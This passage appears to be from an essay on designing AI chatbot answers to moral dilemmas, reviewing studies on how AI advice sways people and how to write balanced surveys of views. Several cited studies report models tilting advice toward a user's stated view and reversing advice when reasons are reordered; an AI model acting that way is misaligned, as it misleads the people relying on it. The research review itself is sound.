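The same model allows an opposite-recommendation test. Among people who had used the sensible version of AdviceAI, altruistic advice moved answers about 6 points toward altruism and selfish advice moved them about 18 points toward selfishness, a gap of 24 points. Among those who had used the useless version, the gap was about 29 points, and the difference between the two gaps was well within chance. An adviser that had just given nonsensical advice could still move people if its latest advice looked reasonable.

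The third study, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. One group read the original reasons. Another read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length the same. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and resent being sold for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved people's answers about 7 points toward selfishness. Adding good reasons moved them roughly 10 points, calculated from the reported averages, but Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points toward altruism. The researchers conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough, and check the reasons only for obvious faults.

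But Landes and colleagues planned the study to detect a difference in final answers of a quarter of a standard deviation, nearly 9 points here, so a 3-point benefit from good reasons could have gone undetected.

The movement was also modest. People who read advice with good reasons or no reasons moved from an average of 25.3 to 16.9. If we treat the advice as the selfish end of the scale, they moved about a ninth of the way there, which is a weight of advice of about 0.11.

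Even these figures may be high for everyday dilemmas in general. When Landes and colleagues tested six dilemmas one by one in the first study, AI advice had a significant effect on only three, and they used two of those three afterwards. Krügel and colleagues likewise chose the bridge case for their follow-up because advice had strongly affected answers to it earlier. Choosing dilemmas this way is sensible for studying why advice works, but it gives a poor estimate of how strongly advice would move people on an untested question, such as the daughter's.

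### Influence or second thoughts

People who answer a hard question twice may change their answer without any advice. In a before-and-after study, this retest noise can look like influence.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 younger and older adults in Japan to judge the switch and bridge dilemmas, then had ChatGPT argue against each person's judgement. About 32% reversed their judgement on the switch and 37% on the bridge. But the six-point scale had no midpoint, so a move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal, and because ChatGPT always took the opposite side, every reversal looked like a concession to it. Less confident people were more likely to reverse, which would be expected whether the argument had persuaded them or they had simply been wavering.

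A group that answers twice without advice would show how much people's answers change on their own. Neither of the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues had a no-advice group, nor did any of the three studies by Landes and colleagues. Their comparisons between opposite recommendations still hold, since these changes should affect both groups alike. But the 18.5-point average and the 7-point shift after a bare recommendation may include changes that would have happened anyway. Everyone in the study that found the 7-point shift received selfish advice, so it had no group with opposite advice for comparison.

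Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a no-advice group to the trolley experiment. Of 111 people in Japan who received no advice, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice on one of four questions, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. The advice moved judgements about pulling the switch in both directions but had no detectable effect on judgements about pushing the stranger.

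Ikeda says that only the no-advice group could have revealed this difference from the earlier results. That can't be the whole explanation, because Krügel and colleagues found a large gap in the bridge dilemma between groups given opposite advice, and adding a no-advice group would not have removed it. The two studies also differed in country, language and the wording of the advice. Ikeda's no-advice group took part some weeks earlier and answered all four questions, so it was not a randomly assigned control. With only about 113 people in each advice condition, the experiment could have missed a 10-point gap in the bridge dilemma, but it is very unlikely to have missed a 38-point gap.

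The natural control for a hybrid answer is the survey of views by itself. A designer can randomly assign people to read the survey alone, the survey with one recommendation, or the survey with the opposite recommendation, then measure how far apart the two recommendations move people's judgments and whether one has a stronger effect than the other.

### Which way the advice leans

An opposite-recommendation test, which randomly assigns people one of two opposing recommendations, measures how far an AI could move them. The direction in which a real chatbot moves people depends on what it recommends, which isn't random.

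In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) asked whether language models would make suitable aids for judges. They gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, mostly versions of the trolley problem, and compared the models' choices with those of human participants. The models chose to intervene in 64% of responses, and humans in 52%. Intervening typically meant sacrificing fewer people to save more. No judge or other user read the models' advice, so the study did not measure how much it would influence anyone.

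Combining the two kinds of study gives a rough estimate of how much an AI's recommendations could change its users' views. Suppose that opposite recommendations produce a 38-point gap in approval, as ChatGPT's did on the bridge dilemma. If an AI recommends intervening in 64% of cases rather than 52%, its users' approval of intervening should rise by 12% of 38, or between 4 and 5 points. For GPT-4 alone, which intervened in 79% of responses, the rise would be about 10 points. This assumes that recommendations are equally influential on every dilemma, which they probably aren't, but it shows how a moderate lean could shift opinion when very many people consult the same system.

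Instructions did not reliably remove the lean toward utilitarian choices. When Engel and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat human dignity as absolute and never to trade lives against each other, it still made the utilitarian choice about 70% of the time. The same instruction reduced the newer o3-mini's rate from 76% to 13%, but asking it to balance dignity against the number of lives saved hardly changed the rate. A designer who writes "weigh both sides fairly" into a chatbot's instructions should therefore check what it recommends.

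All three models are now old, and the human figures came partly from visitors to a website of trolley puzzles, who may not resemble the public. A model's moral lean can also change with an update. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

### Telling anchoring from reasoned change

A wide gap is not necessarily a bad sign, because careful readers who are given different reasons might properly reach different conclusions. In the laptop study, people who read selfish advice learned what the extra $100 could pay for, while people who read altruistic advice learned about trust within a family.

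A hybrid answer allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can show two groups the same survey of views and reverse the recommendation for one of them. Both groups read that the daughter's promise may bind her even more now, and that it may always have been about her father's welfare. If the groups end up 20 points apart, the survey's reasons can't explain the gap, which leaves the recommendation and any reason the AI gives for it.

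A further test is to remove that reason, so that the AI says only "I would start looking for a care home". If the gap closes, the reason probably caused it. If the gap stays, people may be deferring to the AI or anchored on its recommendation, or they may be thinking of reasons of their own. A bare recommendation can prompt that, and the neutral restatement in the laptop study gave readers both prices to think about.

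For the same reason, the finding that reasons add nothing to a recommendation's effect doesn't prove that everyone defers. People who receive reasons might weigh them, while people who receive none might trust the recommendation, and the two groups could move equally far. Landes and colleagues have good evidence that a recommendation can move people without reasons, but weaker evidence that people ignore the reasons they are given.

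A researcher could separate deference from anchoring by telling some participants, truthfully, that a coin toss chose the recommendation. These participants would have no reason to defer to it, so any remaining gap would suggest anchoring. The warning might make some people lean against the recommendation to compensate, which would hide part of the effect.

Asking people again later also seems promising, since we might expect an anchor's effect to fade and a reason that someone has understood to last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas, discuss them all with a chatbot a week later, and judge them again without the chatbot two weeks after that. The chatbot argued from moral rules with half of the people and from consequences with the other half.

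Each chatbot moved people toward its own principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments.

That is possible, but someone who deferred to the advice may also keep deferring to it, or may repeat an answer because she remembers giving it. Discussing 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that always argues from the same principle is also far more exposure than reading one recommendation. Testing people on a new case would reveal more than repeating the old one. If the daughter changed her view of the promise because she came to see it as being about her father's welfare, she should be able to apply that thought when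 the home asks about locking his door at night. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies, which is harder to explain by memory of an earlier answer.

### A worked test of two hybrid designs

None of the experiments above gave people a full survey of views followed by a recommendation, so a designer who wants to know how strongly a hybrid answer pulls will have to test it. Suppose she suspects that a recommendation pulls less when it comes after the survey than when it opens the answer. She writes one survey of the care-home question and two recommendations of equal length, one for a care home and one for keeping him at home with a night carer. Each participant reads one of the four combinations and says whether the daughter should choose the care home. The results might look like this (the figures are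 invented):

| Design | AI recommends a care home | AI recommends home care | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | 60% say care home | 40% say care home | 20 points |
| Recommendation last | 55% say care home | 45% say care home | 10 points |

Moving the recommendation has halved its pull. To have a good chance of detecting this, the designer needs more people than she might expect.

A percentage based on *n* people has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true proportion. The variance is largest, 0.25/*n*, when *p* is one half. The difference between the two gaps depends on all four percentages, and when each proportion is near one half, their variances add up to about 4 × 0.25/*n*, or 1/*n*. The standard error of the difference, the typical size of the error due to chance, is therefore about 1/√*n*.

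For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The difference here is 10 points, or 0.10:

> 0.10 = 2.8/√*n*, so √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784

She needs 784 people in each of the four cells, or 3,136 in all. Detecting the 20-point gap in a single design would take only about 98 people in each of two groups. An experiment can therefore have more than enough people to show that a recommendation influences them, but far too few to show that one design influences them less than another. With 160 people per cell, about as many as in the trolley follow-up, the designer could reliably detect a difference between the gaps only if it were about 22 points or more.

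Recording answers on a slider would require fewer participants. The second study by Landes and colleagues had the same four-cell structure, with two versions of the adviser and two directions of advice, and it recorded answers before and after the advice. Judging by its standard errors, about 250 people per cell would be enough to detect a 10-point difference on their scale. But a 10-point shift may not change what anyone decides. Asking for a first answer may also make people hold to it more firmly, which would make this a poor way to test advice meant for people who haven't yet made up their minds.

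She should also use several dilemmas, because the recommendation's position might matter in dilemmas about promises but not in ones about money. Before starting, she should decide how to treat people who skim. Leaving out everyone who can't recall the recommendation could mislead her, because more people might miss it in one position than in the other. If she later tests a design that shows the recommendation only on request, she should likewise count everyone she assigned to it, including those who never ask.

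Half the participants will read a recommendation that the AI would not have given. That is acceptable when the case is invented and the researchers explain this afterwards, but not in a live chatbot that people are consulting about their own parents.

The designer could shrink the gap to nothing by hiding the recommendation in small print or giving silly reasons for it, so a smaller gap isn't automatically a better result. She should also ask participants to state the best reason for the option they rejected. If the gap halves when the recommendation comes last and more people can state that reason, the change has probably helped them think. If fewer can, they may just have stopped reading before they reached the recommendation.

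## Writing the survey of views without tilting it

An opposite-recommendation test can't detect a slanted survey. Suppose that with a fair survey, 60% of the people advised to choose a care home say the daughter should choose one, compared with 40% of those advised against it. If the designer slants the survey toward the care home, the figures might rise to 70% and 50%. The slant has changed the answers of ten people in every hundred, but the gap between the groups is still 20 points because both read the same survey.

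In a live chatbot, the survey and the recommendation will often favour the same option. A slanted survey will make "I would start looking for a care home" seem the only sensible conclusion by the time the daughter reaches it. The designer should therefore get the survey right before working on the recommendation.

### Which views qualify

The usual standard for a survey comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term they adapt from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A response that includes all of these answers is Overton-pluralistic.

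Neither half of this definition fits moral questions well. It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a promise outweighs a risk, and large parts of a population have sometimes agreed with cruel views. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions, such as safety rules. Yaacov (2025) makes such a restriction central in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*. He accepts that several answers to one dilemma can be justified if they all meet a universal moral threshold, and his proposed system would filter out arguments that fail it before weighing the rest. The filter would presumably allow "Keep the promise, whatever it costs you" and exclude "lock him in his bedroom and go away for the weekend".

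Whoever sets the threshold makes a moral judgement, so no survey is completely neutral. But a designer can write the threshold down and apply it before anyone knows which option the AI favours.

It is also possible to include too many views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, pair coverage, the share of people's actual views that an answer includes, with validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. Suppose interviews with carers turn up five views about promises like the daughter's, and a survey lists four views, three of which match:

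> coverage = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6
>
> validity = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A model could raise its coverage by listing ten views, but its validity would fall if people held few of the added views, and the daughter would have more to read.

### How much of the range models cover

The largest test of coverage is *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the US and asked each of them three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct views. They counted a view as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

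The models covered between 35% and 41% of the views on average. An answer that covered exactly one view per question would have scored about 17%. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the total to only 69%.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The measure may also score surveys too low. Someone can feel fully represented by an answer because it agrees with her, but only partly represented by a survey that gives her view one accurate sentence out of five. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to present more views and tested them on the same 60 questions. It changed the instructions for its AI judge so that the judge could better evaluate answers that present several views.

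A bland, centrist answer can look neutral because it offends nobody, but it may leave out most of what people think. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of political slant and found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison used only seven models, so the correlation could easily be chance.

There is less evidence about smaller communities. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers that met their criteria for work on Overton pluralism, and none examined a particular country or subgroup. If the daughter's family considers it shameful to send a parent to a home, these benchmarks provide little evidence of whether a chatbot would include that view.

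### The values models leave out

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied dilemmas closer to hers. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to remove the forum's style. For each dilemma, they asked language models for a verdict and a reason as many times as there were human comments, then compared the models' answers with the commenters'.

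The models' verdicts matched people's less closely when people disagreed with each other. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of the GPT models' verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Even the best models often kept giving the same verdict when people were split.

The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values and found that the models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models relied on mostly the same common values as people but mentioned them far more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The values that people mentioned disproportionately often included convenience,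 communication and prosperity.

Part of this difference is unsurprising, because dozens of people will bring more varied experience to a dilemma than one model asked dozens of times. The models were also defending verdicts rather than writing surveys. Still, a model that kept the same habits when writing a survey for the daughter would cover her father's autonomy and well-being but might leave out the cost of the home or the possibility of talking to her brother first.

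To give the models other values to work with, Russo and colleagues identified the values people tend to raise on each topic, drew many small sets from them, and asked the models to judge each dilemma by one set at a time. This reduced the average difference from human verdicts to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best earlier method, and lowered the top ten values' share of mentions to 51.3%.

They also merged several of these sets into a single answer, which is close to writing a survey. A hundred people who compared the merged answers with ordinary ones rated them as more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. A company that relied on user preferences would therefore have little reason to broaden its surveys.

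All the human judgements came from one English-language forum, so the values it supplies are probably Western. A designer could use the same method with a list from elsewhere, or just ask the model what someone who cares most about money, family reputation or keeping her word would say.

### How much space each view gets

Once the views are chosen, a writer can give them equal space, or divide the space by popularity or by the strength of their arguments. The first two methods can differ widely, as a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues shows. Its participants held six distinct views on gun control, including one held by 61% of them and another held by 5%. An answer that covered only those two would include a third of the views but represent about two-thirds of the people.

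Popularity seems a poor guide here, because the daughter wants to know what she should do, and a majority can be wrong about that. A model's estimate of what is popular may also be inaccurate. Strength of argument is a better basis in principle, but the AI would have to judge it. If it rates the case for a care home strongest and gives that case the most space, it has started recommending a care home before the labelled recommendation.

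Giving each view equal space can create false balance, where a view with little support appears as well supported as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that language models were bad at this.

Much of the difficulty goes away if the writer treats facts and values differently. The survey should follow the evidence about whether the father is likely to wander again, even if some relatives insist that he will be fine. It should give about the same space to every qualifying view on whether his safety outweighs the promise, and it can briefly note when very few people hold a view.

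Whether views get equal space also depends on how the writer counts them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when views have equal weight, splitting one into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If "he would be safer" and "he would have trained staff" appear as separate views, the case for the care home gets two shares of the space. A safer method is to group reasons by the action they support, and to separate them only when the people who hold them would act differently in some realistic case.

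### Wording each view for the people who hold it

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test also works for a single sentence. A writer can show the description of each view to a few people who hold that view and ask whether it is accurate. Someone who believes the daughter must keep her promise would probably reject "some people feel guilty about breaking promises", because it describes an emotion and gives no reason to keep the promise.

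A survey of views needs to give people's positions as well as the topics they raise. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. The best model, prompted to write as various kinds of reader, covered 98% of the topics that people raised, but every model covered considerably fewer of their perspectives. A survey of the care-home question could likewise mention the promise, the wandering and the strain on the daughter without giving anyone's position on them.

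Here is a survey that does most things wrong, with letters marking the tilts:

> Some people feel that a promise is a promise (a). But you made this one before anyone knew about the dementia (b), and next time a driver may not see him in the dark (c). Experts agree that safety must come first (d). Others would say that he deserves professional care, that he might enjoy the company, and that you can't look after him if you are exhausted (e).

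- **(a)** The view gets a feeling and a slogan where it should have a reason.
- **(b)** The survey answers this view immediately and answers no other.
- **(c)** The danger of staying is vivid, but nothing describes him in a strange bedroom, asking when he can go home.
- **(d)** Experts can say how dangerous wandering is, but not how much a promise should count. The survey also names no experts.
- **(e)** Three reasons for the same option look like three more views.

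The survey also never mentions a night carer. This may be the hardest tilt to notice, because there is no phrase to object to.

A fairer version might run:

> One view is that you should keep your promise. He relied on your word when he could still choose, and he can no longer release you from it. A move would take him away from rooms he knows. A second view is that you should move him to a care home. You made the promise to protect him, and it no longer does if he goes out alone at night. A home would have staff awake while you sleep. A third view is that the promise commits you to trying, but there is a limit to what you must sacrifice. You would first try a night carer or a door alarm. If that failed, or wore you out, you could move him without having broken your promise. People who hold these views can agree that he is likely to wander again, but they disagree about what the promise was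 for and how much you owe him.

Each view now has three sentences and about 40 words, and none is followed by a rebuttal. This version may still favour the last view a little. That view can look like the sensible compromise just because it falls between the other two, and readers may give it extra weight because they read it last.

### Keeping the conversation out of the survey

So far the daughter has asked a single question. In a real conversation, she might describe the wandering first, mention the promise three messages later, and say in between that she has more or less decided. Any of this could affect what the AI writes.

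In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested how stable models' moral judgements are under such changes. They took 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against, and simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They varied the order of the reasons, whether these came in one message or two, and whether the user stated a view. An AI judge rated each model's advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

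No model passed every test. All ignored irrelevant remarks, such as a comment about the weather, and most responded sensibly to relevant new facts. But swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, and splitting the reasons between two messages reversed it in 10% to 24%.

Some of these switches may be noise, since Tennant and colleagues used only one random seed per model, and advice close to the midpoint can cross it after a tiny change. But chance doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the models systematically favoured whichever reason came last. This effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages.

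The user's opinion had a smaller average effect. It moved the GPT and Gemini models toward her view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale and had no significant effect on Claude. Once the models knew which option the user preferred, they also used more language that justified it. A survey is made of justifications, so this could tilt it even if the AI's verdict stayed the same. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models also covered fewer perspectives when they knew what the user believed.

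A designer can reduce both effects by having the AI summarize the conversation neutrally, then write the survey from that summary alone. The summary should keep the daughter's facts, including what her father was afraid of, and drop her remark that she has more or less decided. The designer can also run the recommendation step on two summaries that list the considerations in opposite orders. If the recommendation changes, it depends too much on the order to be worth giving.

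### Whether a wider survey widens the reader's thinking

A fair and complete survey may still do little for its reader. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 29 people considered whether a company should tell customers about a product defect. One group had to use an AI before answering, one could choose to, and one was not allowed to. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from counted the perspectives in it, such as legal, technical or customer-centred, and the kinds of argument participants gave against their own position.

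| Group | People | Mean perspectives | Mean counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forbidden | 10 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| AI optional | 10 | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| AI required | 9 | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The difference in perspectives was statistically significant, but the difference in counterarguments was not. Most people in each of the three groups concluded that the company should tell its customers.

This evidence is weak. Choi is an independent researcher who worked alone and without an ethics review. He or she recruited the three groups separately, so they may have differed from the start. Only one person in the optional group reported using an AI. People in the required group could draw on the AI's answers, so their longer lists may reflect what the AI wrote more than how they thought.

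The counterargument result matters more for a hybrid answer, because a reader who can argue against her own position is better able to resist a recommendation. But the study had about ten people per group, so it could have missed even a large improvement, and its dilemma had such a clear answer that there was little to argue about.

### The guess-the-recommendation check

The AI should write the survey before it chooses a recommendation. A language model produces text in sequence, so if it has already written "I would start looking for a care home", whatever it writes next is likely to fit that advice. The daughter can still see the recommendation first, since software can rearrange the parts afterwards. Requesting the survey separately, without mentioning a recommendation, is safer because a model asked for both may choose a recommendation in its reasoning before it writes the survey.

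Even then, the model may favor one option before it states a verdict. To check for this, the designer can show readers only the survey and ask them to guess which option the AI will recommend.

Readers may guess the recommendation correctly even if the survey is balanced, because they may expect any chatbot to put safety first and choose "care home". The designer therefore needs a second group who see only the question. Suppose 65 of 100 people guess "care home" from the question alone, and 80 of another 100 guess it after reading the survey. The rate is 15 percentage points higher with the survey, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

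Readers can also guess the recommendation from a fair survey when the reasons are one-sided, so the check works best on questions that divide thoughtful people. If readers guess correctly more often, the designer can ask them which phrase revealed the recommendation, rewrite it and test again with new readers. Repeating the test over a few dozen dilemmas would show whether the AI's surveys usually lean toward its own recommendations.

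The check is weakest at catching omissions. A survey that never mentions a night carer could leave readers evenly split between the two options it does mention. To find such gaps, the designer has to ask people with different views whether the survey includes theirs.

An AI could do some of this checking more cheaply. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of people's ratings produced a similar ranking of the models to the real ratings (a correlation of 0.88), although it noticeably overrated one model. But *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online arguments, reports that leading models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. The tilted survey above opens with a concession ("Some people feel that a promise is a promise. But..."), so a model might miss the tilt that a human reader would notice first.

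## Where to put the recommendation

The AI should write the survey before the recommendation, but the daughter does not have to read them in that order. The designer can put the recommendation above or below the survey, or use a decide-first design, which shows the recommendation only after she has recorded her own judgement.

If the answer opens with "I would start looking for a care home", she knows which option the AI prefers before she reads the views. She may then read "he can no longer release you from it" as an objection the AI has presumably dealt with, rather than as a reason to keep her promise. She may also stop reading after the first sentence. But she can watch for bias towards that option as she reads the survey.

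A recommendation at the end lets her react to each view before she knows what the AI thinks. It will also be fresh in her mind when she makes her own decision, and it can look like the survey's result, as if the AI had chosen the care home by adding up the views.

In a decide-first design, she might read the survey and choose between "keep him at home", "care home" and "not sure" before the recommendation appears. She can then compare the recommendation with her own answer. But she may defend her answer just because she gave it, even if the AI raises a point she had missed.

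People can be influenced more by whatever comes first, which psychologists call primacy, or by whatever comes last, which they call recency. A designer therefore needs some idea of which effect to expect.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is a well-known attempt to predict this. In this model, people start from their current belief and adjust it according to how strongly each new item supports or undermines it (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*). A strong belief loses more to a negative item than a weak one does, and gains less from a positive item (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

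Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents how far the daughter believes that she should choose a care home. Each argument has a strength from 0 to 1, and so does her sensitivity to arguments of that kind:

> after an argument for: new belief = old belief + sensitivity × strength × (1 − old belief)
>
> after an argument against: new belief = old belief − sensitivity × strength × old belief

(These equations are for judging whether a claim is true. The model treats estimates of a quantity differently.)

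Say she starts at 0.5, has full sensitivity, and reads one argument on each side, each of strength 0.6:

> for, then against: 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, then 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32
>
> against, then for: 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

Whether she ends up leaning towards or against a care home depends on the order in which she hears the same two arguments. The second argument can shift her belief further because the first has moved it away from the conclusion the second supports.

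With full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two arguments' strengths, whatever her starting view. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Full sensitivity is an extreme assumption. If her sensitivity were 0.5 for both arguments, the gap would shrink to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Order makes no difference in these equations if both arguments support the same side. Arguments for a care home with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 take her from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes the same prediction for auditors, who largely work by evaluating one piece of evidence after another.

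Two sets of experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the prediction for conflicting evidence. People gave more weight to the items that came later, and this recency effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. The effect persisted after the researchers trained people to understand the task.

### When the model predicts primacy

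Recency is only one of the model's predictions. When people judge once, at the end, and the items are simple, Hogarth and Einhorn expected them to form an impression from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything else. The first item then counts for more. When the items are long or unfamiliar, people can't hold them all in mind, so they update as they go even if nobody asks them to. In a long series they tire and respond less to later items. For conflicting evidence, this gives:

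| When the person judges | Few, simple items | Few, complex items | Many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each item | Recency | Recency | Toward primacy |
| Once, at the end | Primacy | Recency | Toward primacy |

A hybrid answer has few items, and the daughter will normally judge after reading them all. The prediction therefore depends on whether three 40-word views count as simple or complex. They are short, but arguments about what a promise was for may be new to her, and she has to weigh them against one another. They seem more complex than simple, which would mean recency, although other readers of the model could reasonably disagree.

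### What this implies for a closing recommendation

If the reader updates as she reads, the model predicts that a closing recommendation will affect her view much more than an opening one. Suppose that, in an opposite-recommendation test, each recommendation has the effect of an argument of strength 0.3, and the survey contains one argument of strength 0.6 on each side.

At the end of the answer, the two recommendations leave readers 0.30 apart, whatever they believed after the survey. At the beginning they also push readers 0.30 apart, from 0.5 to either 0.65 or 0.35, but the survey then brings the two groups back together. Each argument of strength 0.6 removes 60% of the remaining gap:

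> 0.30 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048

So the opening recommendation has about a sixth of the closing one's effect. The designer in the earlier worked test suspected instead that a recommendation would have less effect if it came last.

The order of the views in the survey matters too. If the argument against a care home comes last, a closing recommendation for a care home moves the daughter from 0.32 to 0.52. If the argument for a care home comes last, the same recommendation moves her from 0.68 to 0.78. A designer who always puts the AI's preferred view last gives it a recency advantage before the recommendation appears. Varying the order of the views between answers, independently of the recommendation, would prevent this.

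### Where the model may not fit

The model treats every item as new evidence, but a recommendation rests mostly on arguments already given in the survey. A reader who had fully weighed those arguments would have no reason to change her view again, except to the extent that she trusted the AI's judgement. The strength of 0.3 in the example therefore represents a mixture of trust, deference and anchoring, and could vary greatly between readers.

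A more serious problem is that the example gives each argument the same strength wherever it appears, when the main worry about an opening recommendation is that it changes how people read what follows. Suppose an opening recommendation leads readers to give the opposing argument half its usual strength, 0.3 instead of 0.6. The gap between the two groups then rises from about 0.05 to 0.38, which is larger than the gap with a closing recommendation. So the prediction about position can reverse if an early recommendation makes readers discount the other side.

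It isn't clear that people do this. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that researchers often attribute primacy to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what fits one's existing opinion. But the paper's mathematical model of that bias usually predicts recency. It produces primacy only in the unusual case where people respond to an opinion by moving away from it.

The equations also leave out commitment. If the daughter records a judgement after reading the survey, the model treats this as one more step and predicts that a later recommendation will have its full effect. But if she became committed to her answer, she would be less sensitive to anything that contradicts it.

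### Evidence that what comes first can matter more

Some experiments have found strong primacy. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes one by Bond and colleagues, in which 48% of people said they would buy a product when they read its description first, compared with 22% when they saw its price first. This fits the model, since people judged once and saw only a few, presumably simple, items.

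An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) comes closer to a hybrid answer. People read background information about a quantity and then estimated it. They saw a number that could act as an anchor either before or after the background information. The researchers divided the distance between each estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull toward the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second.

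If a recommendation worked like this anchor, it would influence readers more when placed above the survey than below it. But the paper reports an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, while its own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact figures. The anchor was also a number given without reasons, unlike a recommendation about a promise. And the background information presumably helped people find the right answer, which a survey of moral views can't do.

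Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from order effects. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* that the order of information affected how experienced tax professionals revised their beliefs about ambiguous questions, while their clients' preferences did not. Inexperienced professionals were influenced by client preferences but not by order.

### Seeing the AI's answer from the start

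Experiments with AI advice have mostly compared showing the advice alongside the evidence with showing it after people have made a first judgement. Two older experiments show what can happen when the advice is present from the start.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's prediction. In their first experiment, 47 people had between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether each student would pass a class, with the AI's prediction always in view. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to see whether people would notice. People rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

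The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Some participants had 25 seconds for each student about whom the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for each of the others. On low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, hardly more often than people who had 17.5 seconds for every student (36.4%). A group that also learned whether the AI's confidence was low or high was right 43.8% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues could not separate the effect of that information from that of the extra time.

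People who had 25 seconds and no AI were right on 61.8% of the same kind of cases. So seeing a wrong prediction made even the group that did best with the AI 18 points less accurate. Giving the daughter time to think after an opening recommendation may help, but on this evidence she would still do worse than if she hadn't seen it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two workflows. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with each X-ray. The other eight made their diagnoses first, then saw the AI's assessments and could revise them.

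When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who had seen the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had decided first. With only 19 people, this difference could be due to chance. A second comparison gives clearer evidence. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should have looked similar.

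| AI's confidence | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% reported | 25% reported |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% reported | 40% reported |

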